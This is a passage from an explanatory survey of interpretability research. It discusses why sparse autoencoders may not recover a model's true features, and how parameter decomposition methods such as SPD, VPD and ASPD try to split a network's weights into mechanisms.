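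The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. Training also limits the meta-SAE to a few active latents per direction on average, so its latents may be combinations too. The result is good evidence that "Einstein" can be broken down into smaller parts, but it doesn't show that "scientists" can't be broken down further. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

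### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a failure that is harder to spot. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that can name the first letter of a word when prompted. One latent activated on most words that start with S, so anyone looking at examples would have labelled it "starts with S". But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell that word correctly.

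A different latent was active on "short" in its various forms. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but its value on "short" was about five times as high, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Removing it had a large effect on the model's answer, but removing only the part of it that didn't point along "starts with S" had little effect, so the "short" latent had absorbed the information about the first letter.

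The reason is the same as with blue squares. Every "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with two clean latents must use both for that word. If the "short" latent includes some "starts with S", the other can stay off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only with another, without changing its overall frequency, the SAE learned one latent that mixed the two and another that stayed off when both were present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this case. In real language models, they found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

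Absorption is worse than splitting. If a "starts with L" latent splits into one for capital L and one for small l, as also happened in these SAEs, a researcher can find both and add them. Absorption leaves gaps in a latent that otherwise seems to match its label, and the latents that cover the missing cases could be anywhere in the dictionary. A latent labelled "deception" might not activate on one kind of deception, and the examples that activate it most would not reveal this.

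The experiment with four artificial features also shows that an SAE can fail even when a correct list exists. The researchers had made the features themselves, and the SAE had exactly the right number of latents, but it still got the list wrong. So when SAEs disagree about a language model's features, the model may have no canonical list, or it may have one that SAEs can't find.

### Same data, different seed

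If the list is unique, two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings should produce the same list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this by changing only the random seed, which sets the encoder's and decoder's starting values. The paper pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. It counts a latent as shared if its encoder vector and decoder direction each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

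In Pythia 160M, a small open model made for research, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

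The overlap depends on the method. Older SAEs, which include the sparsity penalty in the loss, overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, and longer training increased the overlap. But overlap fell as the dictionary grew, whereas we would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were converging on a single correct list.

### Good labels for an untrained network

People often give convincing labels as their first evidence for a dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, trained SAEs on them, and had a language model label the latents. They then measured how well each label identified the tokens on which its latent was active.

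In many settings, especially with larger models, the random networks' latents scored about as well as the trained networks' latents. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. This suggests that the good labels depend on each token having a consistent embedding. Even a random network turns the word "rugby" into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "rugby" and a labeller can describe it correctly.

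The latents did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In trained networks, this range tended to be wider in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, latents mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. A dictionary for a trained network can therefore contain learned features, but a high average score doesn't show that it does. Shi and colleagues cite a related 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

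### Subspaces that come back

The seed test distinguishes trained from random networks better than labels do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and recorded how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only the decoder directions, and the dictionaries are smaller. When they repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable group collapsed, although the latents could still get good labels.

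In the trained network, removing unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents, to make up for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents but in only 11% of those for stable ones, which more often described phrases or broader meanings.

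But the unstable latents were not just noise. Although individual latents changed from seed to seed, Gerasimov and colleagues found that they spanned much the same subspace, meaning the set of all vectors that combinations of their directions can make. The main directions of this subspace in one run closely approximated the unstable directions in other runs.

A flat map shows how this can happen. Two people can describe every point on it using different pairs of axes, such as north and east or north-east and south-east, and comparing the axes one by one won't show that the map is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial version with 100 features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. Here too a correct list existed, but the SAEs could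 not reliably recover it.

This makes the seed results less damaging to SAEs than they first seemed, but it doesn't establish one correct list of features. The unstable region in GPT-2 is very large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so knowing that a latent lies in it narrows down the latent's meaning very little. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that some latents may be unstable for other reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the result as an example of a general pattern in which a description holds at one level while the parts beneath it change. It recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. On this evidence, a group of directions may sometimes be a better unit than a single direction.

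### Days in a circle

Some features seem to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months form another circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent which day it is.

A two-dimensional feature might be just two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation or shift, it separates into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, because knowing one may give little information about the other. Breeds of dog might be an example of parts that are never active together, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. The circle of days doesn't fit either case well,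 because its horizontal and vertical positions constrain each other and both are nonzero for most days. Engels and colleagues also found evidence from interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles in calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes a given number of days after another.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" accepts the linear representation hypothesis's claim that the residual stream is a sum of sparse features, but rejects its claim that each feature has only one dimension. It instead allows each feature its own small subspace, nearly at right angles to the others.

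### What a dictionary does to a curve

A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three latents, such as three pointing 120 degrees apart, to rebuild every point on a circle. A point midway between two of these directions needs both latents at a value of 1, for a total of 2, whereas a latent pointing straight at it would need only a value of 1. The penalty is proportional to this total, so adding latents lowers it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows this on a toy circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents. The SAE "tiles" the circle by giving each latent an arc, and narrower arcs reduce the total loss slightly. The days of the week could therefore appear in the list as seven separate entries, with no indication that they form a circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and looking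 at what each group rebuilt together.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined the curves and surfaces, usually called manifolds, that represent years, colours, temperatures and other quantities. They found many overlapping latents, more than the number of dimensions required, rather than the ideal of a small fixed group that spans the subspace containing the curve. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A label for one of these latents would be hard to write and would not suggest that the model has a timeline. Bhalla and colleagues also note that latents can tile a curve in many equally good ways, which may be one reason why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree.

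Anthropic's most detailed example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of limited width, so to predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. The model represents this count in more than one dimension, although a probe that reads it along a single direction works very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing only those six dimensions with the values for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

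Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions, while a straight line doesn't keep neighbouring counts distinct enough. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps them reasonably far apart.

Their dictionary covered this curve with ten latents, usually with two active at a time. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two correct descriptions of the same thing, but they say the list of latents carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks one simple object into many pieces and interactions. They needed the latents to find the curve, though. Their early attempts to find the count with probes had failed because they didn't yet know what to look for. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up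 on open models, reports similar latents and adds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

The line-break study also contains some of the best evidence in favour of a natural list. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into nearly the same ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues call "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line fixes where the first range begins and that the rest follow from it. (Some latents did still split according to the width of the line.)

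A smooth curve can also mislead, because researchers draw the circle for the days of the week through only seven average activations, one for each day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points in between represent anything. They moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next.

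Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would land between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had reported that early times shift a day towards the previous one and late times towards the next, as if position on the circle tracked time through the week. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation by similar amounts. Moving a day's activation halfway to its neighbour's had almost no effect on the model's prediction of a train's departure hour, although moving it in a different direction, off the circle, shifted the prediction by an hour or two. Days in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either.

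For the days of the week, then, seven entries may be closer to what the model represents than a continuous ring, as long as the description includes their circular order. This may not hold for other curves. The character count takes many more values, and Bhalla and colleagues report that behaviour changes smoothly when they steer along curves for quantities such as temperature.

### Working without one correct list

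Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A small dictionary may be enough to tell whether a text is about chemistry, while finding mentions of one particular element may require a larger one. This advice is sensible when a researcher knows what to look for and can check the result. It is less useful for discovering what a model represents, because the researcher has no specific task to guide the choice of size.

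Another reply is to change how SAEs train. A nested dictionary has to work at several levels of detail at once. In a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, a small first group of latents must rebuild the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This should discourage absorption. If the first group contains "starts with S" but not "short", the "starts with S" latent has to be active on "short" as well. A related type, HierarchicalTopK, applies the idea to the number of active latents, so that the reconstruction must work with only a few of them and improve as more join in. Gerasimov and colleagues compared it with other types on GPT-2, with the same dictionary size and similar sparsity:

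| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Nesting makes the list much more reproducible and the reconstruction slightly worse. The plain ReLU version is the most stable and the least accurate, so stability alone doesn't show that a list is correct. An SAE can produce similar latents on each run partly because it leaves out whatever is hard to recover consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling latents from many runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and using them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionaries explained nearly as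 much variance as ordinary TopK ones. Neither approach deals with curves. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that the curves were still spread over too many latents.

One could also accept over-splitting as the lesser problem. A latent that mixes unrelated things is hard to interpret, while one that is too narrow is still accurate, and a researcher can group it with others. Chanin and colleagues say something similar about ordinary splitting, that whether one "starts with L" latent or two is more useful depends on the purpose. But this argument only holds up to a point. With enough latents, an SAE could have one for every activation in its training data. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, but reveal nothing about what the activations have in common.

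Long before that point, narrow latents for common features may take up dictionary space that could have gone to rare ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* raises this as a possible result of tiling, because an SAE can lower its loss by dividing a common curve more finely instead of learning something new. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in the character count and did not find it, since their larger dictionaries divided the count into roughly the same ranges as their smaller ones. The harm from over-splitting therefore probably differs from one feature to another, and researchers can't yet predict which features a larger dictionary will divide.

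## Why might describing activations miss what the model computes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only from a layer's activations, so it can't separate patterns the model uses from patterns that are merely present. In January 2025, researchers made this worry more precise by distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model.

Features of the activations are those that best explain the statistical pattern of the values at a layer. One way to look for them is to find the set that records the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are those its own computations use. To find them, you would look for the set that makes the whole network's causal graph as simple as possible, with few connections between one layer's features and the next. With the red and blue squares and circles, a "blue square" feature may let you record the activations in fewer bits, even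 if every later layer uses colour and shape separately.

The worry applies to any method that divides up one layer's activations in isolation, such as reading single neurons or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

### Patterns that the model ignores

Suppose a model takes in two numbers, x and y, and the points (x, y) in the data always lie on a complicated curve. The model has not learned this relationship and treats x and y as unrelated. Its activations are still functions of x and y, so they lie on a curve too, and a researcher who finds that curve may mistake it for something the model has learned.

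Real text contains so many such regularities that a model of limited size can't use them all. Many of the unused ones will still show up in its activations. A full account of the activations could therefore be harder to produce than a full account of the model, because it would include facts about the world that the model's computation doesn't use.

A model may also use the same pattern as an SAE but divide it up differently. For example, an SAE might cover a curve in a ten-dimensional activation space with 500 latents, each active on a short stretch. The model's later layers might read the same curve through 100 directions, which are coarser than the latents along most of the curve but much finer along a few stretches that matter for the output. Few of the 500 latents would then match any of the 100 directions. Training the SAE more carefully would not fix the mismatch, because the activations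 alone don't show which stretches matter.

### Squaring a number with ten neurons

The clearest example is a small MLP that takes in one number, x, and learns to output roughly x² using ten ReLU neurons. For x between 0 and 10, this set of weights would do it:

output = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2·ReLU(x − 9)

When x is 3, the first three neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1, and the rest are zero. The output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The network's output is exact at every whole number and off by at most 0.25 in between.

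The rest of the network receives only this output, which is the dot product of the ten activations with the vector (1, 2, 2, …, 2). So only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects what the rest of the network receives. For instance, changing the values 3, 2, 1 to 5, 1, 1 leaves the output at 9. The activations vary along the nine directions at right angles to it only as a by-product of building a curve from straight pieces.

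As x goes from 0 to 10, the ten activations trace a bent path. An SAE or a principal component analysis could describe this path very accurately without finding the direction for x². The SAE might instead learn latents for ranges, such as "x is between 3 and 4", and each would look interpretable.

In a network this small, anyone could find the right direction by reading the output weights. This is much harder when many circuits share the same neurons. Suppose an MLP layer has 40,000 neurons and computes 80,000 functions, each of which needs ten neurons, so the average neuron contributes to 20 functions. The layer writes its results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace, in which perhaps one direction matters, and the subspaces overlap. A dictionary trained on these activations would probably find directions that loosely correspond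 to the functions and almost make sense. These directions would seem to interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

### How far the examples go

The researchers who proposed these cases don't consider them conclusive. The cases show how describing activations could go wrong, but not how often it does in trained models, and several objections to them are somewhat persuasive.

Researchers can test for this problem by changing a supposed feature and seeing whether the output changes. This works well for a curve that the model ignores completely, but less well for a wrong division, because changing a direction that is only close to the right one also changes the output. In the squaring network, for example, changing the first neuron alone changes the output, even though that neuron doesn't represent x².

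Another objection is that it may not matter how latents divide up what the model represents. Someone who has found latents for "red square" and "red circle" knows that the model represents red things, whichever way the model groups them. The reply is that the raw activations also contain everything the model represents, but badly arranged, so the whole task is to find the right arrangement. This reply seems correct if the aim is to explain a computation, but either arrangement will do if the aim is only to detect when something red is present.

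A method can also take later computation into account. In the squaring network, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations (how much the output changes for a small change in each) is (1, 2, 2, …, 2) for every x, so analyzing gradients finds the direction immediately. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, also use more than one set of activations. But using such methods means accepting the main point, that the activations at a single layer are not enough.

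### Readable but unused

The same problem came up earlier with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. In the first example above, a probe could read the position along the curve perfectly, although the model never uses it. The untrained, random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied are an extreme case. A probe could probably identify the input word from their activations, but those networks had not learned to do anything with that information.

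A low score on a linear probe also doesn't show that a feature is absent, because the probe may do badly on features in superposition that a ReLU decoder could recover. Shi and colleagues add that a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value very accurately.

Even when a model uses a feature, the best direction for measuring it may be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, −0.75) can be used to measure feature 1 without interference from feature 2, because its dot product with feature 2's direction is zero. But adding that vector to the activations would raise feature 1 by about 1.56 and lower feature 2 by about 0.94. To change feature 1 alone, you would have to add (1, 0), which is a poor probe because it picks up 60% of feature 2.

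### Six claims about a feature

To keep such cases apart, Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that someone might make about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Encoded | Some decoder predicts the feature better from the activations than a stated predictor does without them |
| Accessible | A decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy |
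| Identified | A method recovers the feature's direction from samples of activations, leaving open only its sign, its length and its place in the list |
| Substitutable | The model behaves the same way when a reconstruction replaces the activations |
| Causally deployed | Removing or changing the feature alters behaviour through the pathway that the researchers claim |
| Mechanistically faithful | The account predicts how the model's internal values and its behaviour would respond to changes that nobody used in building the account |

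An accurate probe for "plural subject" at the word "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" supports the first two claims. To show that the feature is causally deployed, researchers would have to reverse it and find that the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", and that the change reaches the output through the heads or neurons that supposedly read the feature. To show that their account is mechanistically faithful, they might predict the effect of disabling one of those heads and then test the prediction.

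The claims become more demanding further down the table, but Shi and colleagues don't present each one as implying the one before. A feature's value can be accessible when its direction is not identifiable. A reconstruction can be substitutable without being faithful. In the squaring network, an SAE that rebuilt all ten activations perfectly would leave the output unchanged, even if none of its latents stood for x².

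Most of the evidence for dictionaries concerns reconstruction and steering, so it bears on the fourth and fifth claims. The sixth claim is the one that matters for distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model, because a feature of the model has to be part of a correct account of the computation.

### Splitting the weights

In the squaring network, the direction that matters is the list of output weights. Some researchers therefore want to divide up the weights instead of the activations. One difficulty is that a network has far more weights than activations at any one layer.

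The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which takes the dot product of the incoming activations with a read vector v and outputs a write vector u scaled by the result. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in infinitely many ways. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that earlier ways of factorising weights may produce pieces that add up to the original weights but are neither simple nor sparingly used.

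Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) is a proposed method for splitting a network's weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning that it involves few matrices and has low rank (it needs few read and write pairs). The method treats components that meet all three conditions as the network's mechanisms.

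APD runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network again with only those, and adjusts the components so that the second output matches the first. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in this method. Each component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the network's memory. The method works only if researchers choose k well, and they usually don't know how many mechanisms an input needs. Gradients also often poorly estimate what would happen if a component were missing.

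### Random ablations

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which researchers can later group into larger components. SPD uses far less memory than the method it replaces. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so SPD can identify mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

Instead of fixing k, SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance, g, on each input. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent to produce its output, and 0 means that it can do without it. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

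m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it may end up anywhere between fully off and fully on. The model must still give its original output. A further penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only if weakening it does damage.

SPD did well on toy models small enough for Bushnaq and colleagues to have a good idea of the right answer. One model squeezes five features through two dimensions, much like the example with three features. SPD had 20 subcomponents available but used only five, one per feature. These matched the true weights almost exactly in direction and size, whereas APD's components were about 10% too small. When the researchers inserted a two-dimensional layer that passes its input on unchanged, SPD described it with two subcomponents and left the rest unused.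 An SAE-like method could keep dividing such a layer into narrower pieces, but SPD's pieces must add up to the original matrix.

Another toy model, which uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, shows how hard it can be to know the right decomposition. APD had split the model's output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together, so it treated the whole matrix as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because k was badly chosen. They point out that SPD matches the original computation more closely, but say they were initially unsure which answer to expect. APD's split into roughly one component per function was therefore probably an error, even though people had built the network to be understandable.

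Christensen and Smith (2025) took SPD closer to real language models in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They first trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and copy the token after it. SPD recovered the expected two steps, with one subcomponent in each of five of the six reported matrices and eleven in the other, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

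They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. In the first MLP layer, they found two subcomponents that were active only for Bryant and one that was active only for Woods. Suppressing the directions for one athlete made his sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. GPT-2 could still name Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so they had weakened the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse. Two sentences use very little of a model, though, and Christensen and Smith warn that training can write new computation into the unused parts. They had to change the training losses to discourage this.

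### Decomposing a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a complete, though small, language model. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps most of SPD and makes two main changes.

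The first is to choose some of the ablations adversarially, which rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition would give every training input its own component, designed to produce the right output for that input, and add one last component to make everything sum to the original weights. It would be faithful to the weights and need only one component per input, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works. VPD requires the output to be preserved under every combination of full and partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents. The lookup table fails this test because leaving on the components for other inputs would ruin the output.

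There are too many combinations to test them all, so SPD samples them at random. This measures the average damage but can miss the worst cases. VPD also uses an optimiser to search for the combination that changes the model's output most, and trains the subcomponents to reduce that change.

The second change is a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. One rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated purposes on different inputs, and the penalty on importance doesn't favor separating them. If the matrix is important at 200 positions, that penalty is 200 whether one subcomponent is important at all of them or two are important at 100 each. For each subcomponent, the new penalty multiplies the number of positions where it is important, s, by log₂(1 + s). The total is about 1,530 for one subcomponent with 200 positions and about 1,332 for two with 100 each, so splitting the matrix lowers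 the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and they don't claim that it is the best measure of simplicity.

About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these at each token position, or about 2%. Most were active in recognisable contexts, such as on coordinating conjunctions or on the first character of an emoticon. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents when a language model had to spot the odd one out among passages, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

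To see how much of the model the subcomponents captured, Bushnaq and colleagues measured its prediction loss with different subcomponents switched on. They also worked out how much of the original training a model would need to reach the same loss:

| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
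| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Even small differences in loss matter here, because late in training a model needs a lot of computing power for a small improvement. With only the important subcomponents on, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. The 205 subcomponents per position are therefore a good summary of what the model does, but they leave out much of what it learned later.

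### Splitting, seeds and heads

VPD seems to avoid one of the problems with SAEs, because adding capacity doesn't make it divide the model more finely. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use every time, by a slightly different count from the one above. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, however many they had.

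VPD doesn't give a unique list of parts either. When the researchers changed only the random seed, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's read vector and its closest match in another run was about 0.52, and it was 0.48 for write vectors. For transcoders trained in the usual way, the figures were between 0.61 and 0.81. So VPD reliably finds about the same number of parts, but which parts it finds varies between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions. If so, decomposing the weights doesn't produce a canonical list of parts, which SAEs also failed to find.

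The decomposition did reveal a mechanism spread across several attention heads, which a description in terms of heads would miss. Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before. In this model, one head does so most clearly, but others in the same layer do it too. VPD found a single pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, that produces this behaviour across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect.

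### Six subcomponents or 150

An experiment on one sentence shows why the adversary matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would keep this prediction and found six. Four carry information about being female from "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

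This explanation is short and readable, and it also worked for "The lady lost". But when the adversary chose which of the remaining subcomponents to leave on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" on their own, but in the full model other subcomponents make other words more likely, and something has to counteract them.

When the researchers required the set to withstand the adversary, it grew to 150 subcomponents. Even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443, so some of the computation was still missing. Nobody has worked out what most of the 150 do. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw as the set of six, because researchers usually find circuits by switching off everything else at once.

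The whole decomposition has this weakness too. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can change the output completely. After 20 steps of adversarial search for a damaging combination, the divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83 (zero would mean identical predictions). It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320.

Perfect robustness may be the wrong target, however. When circuits share neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and most of it cancels out. An adversary could remove all the circuits whose noise is negative and keep the positive ones, which would disrupt the output without revealing a mistake in the decomposition. To limit this, the adversary must use the same settings for a whole batch of texts in the test. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should at least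 withstand the ablations people are likely to make in practice.

### An edit by hand

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with one that strongly favours the letter "o", to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, and it affected colons in emoticons much more than colons elsewhere.

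The researchers compared the subcomponent edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers admit that they cherry-picked this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment shows that editing a subcomponent can work, but not that most behaviours have a subcomponent to edit.

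### Weights need inputs

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that dividing up the weights also leaves something out. A matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one corresponds to what the model does with its actual activations. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a single sparse code that has to rebuild the activations, as an SAE's code does, and also determines which pieces of the weight matrix are on. Each piece of the weights is therefore paired with a feature in the activations.

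They compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four passages on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

VPD's components in the two larger models were thus no easier to interpret than random groups of passages. Cao and colleagues also tried to change chosen features without changing others by removing components. In Qwen3 8B, removing ASPD's components was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, while removing VPD's was no more selective than random removal.

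These results cast doubt on whether VPD will work on large models in its present form, but they aren't conclusive. Cao and colleagues tested only one matrix per model, and VPD's inventors say that each new model takes a lot of tuning. ASPD also drops the requirements that the components add up to the weights and that the output survive ablations, because these had mixed or harmful effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. Those requirements tied the components to the model's computation. Since ASPD's code is trained partly by rebuilding activations, it could also inherit the SAE's tendency to learn "blue square" rather than "blue" and "square". ASPD's components are easier to read, but they may not be closer to the model's features.

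A more general objection is that weights mean nothing until you know what they act on. Suppose a network sorts inputs into A and B. You could understand every weight and still not know whether the network is safe, because the same weights could be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are. Similarly, Craver's device subtracts its inputs, but if those inputs are logarithms, it thereby divides the numbers they represent.

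In practice, parameter decomposition uses activations as well as weights. VPD calculates each subcomponent's importance from the model's activations on real text, and a language model labels the subcomponent after reading up to 30 passages on which it is important. Dividing the weights may show researchers where one mechanism ends and another begins, but they still need inputs to find out what each mechanism is about.

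This dependence on inputs limits what a decomposition can rule out. VPD counts a subcomponent as important only if the model needs it somewhere in the training text. If a mechanism responds only to a secret phrase that never appears in that text, removing it doesn't hurt the model's performance there, so VPD need not give it a subcomponent of its own. Its weights would still be part of the total, perhaps in the small remainder that VPD can ignore.

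## What does a circuit description add?

A circuit description shows how one feature in a network leads to another, by setting out which components pass information to which others and what each does with it. Even an accurate list of features leaves this out. For "The keys to the cabinet", the list might contain "plural subject" at "keys" and "a verb comes next" at "cabinet", but not how "plural subject" influences the verb.

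### A subgraph and its tests

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) represent a model's whole computation as a graph. The nodes are terms in the forward pass, such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings, and the edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To see what a circuit does on its own, researchers run the model while knocking out every node outside the circuit, replacing those nodes' activations with fixed values.

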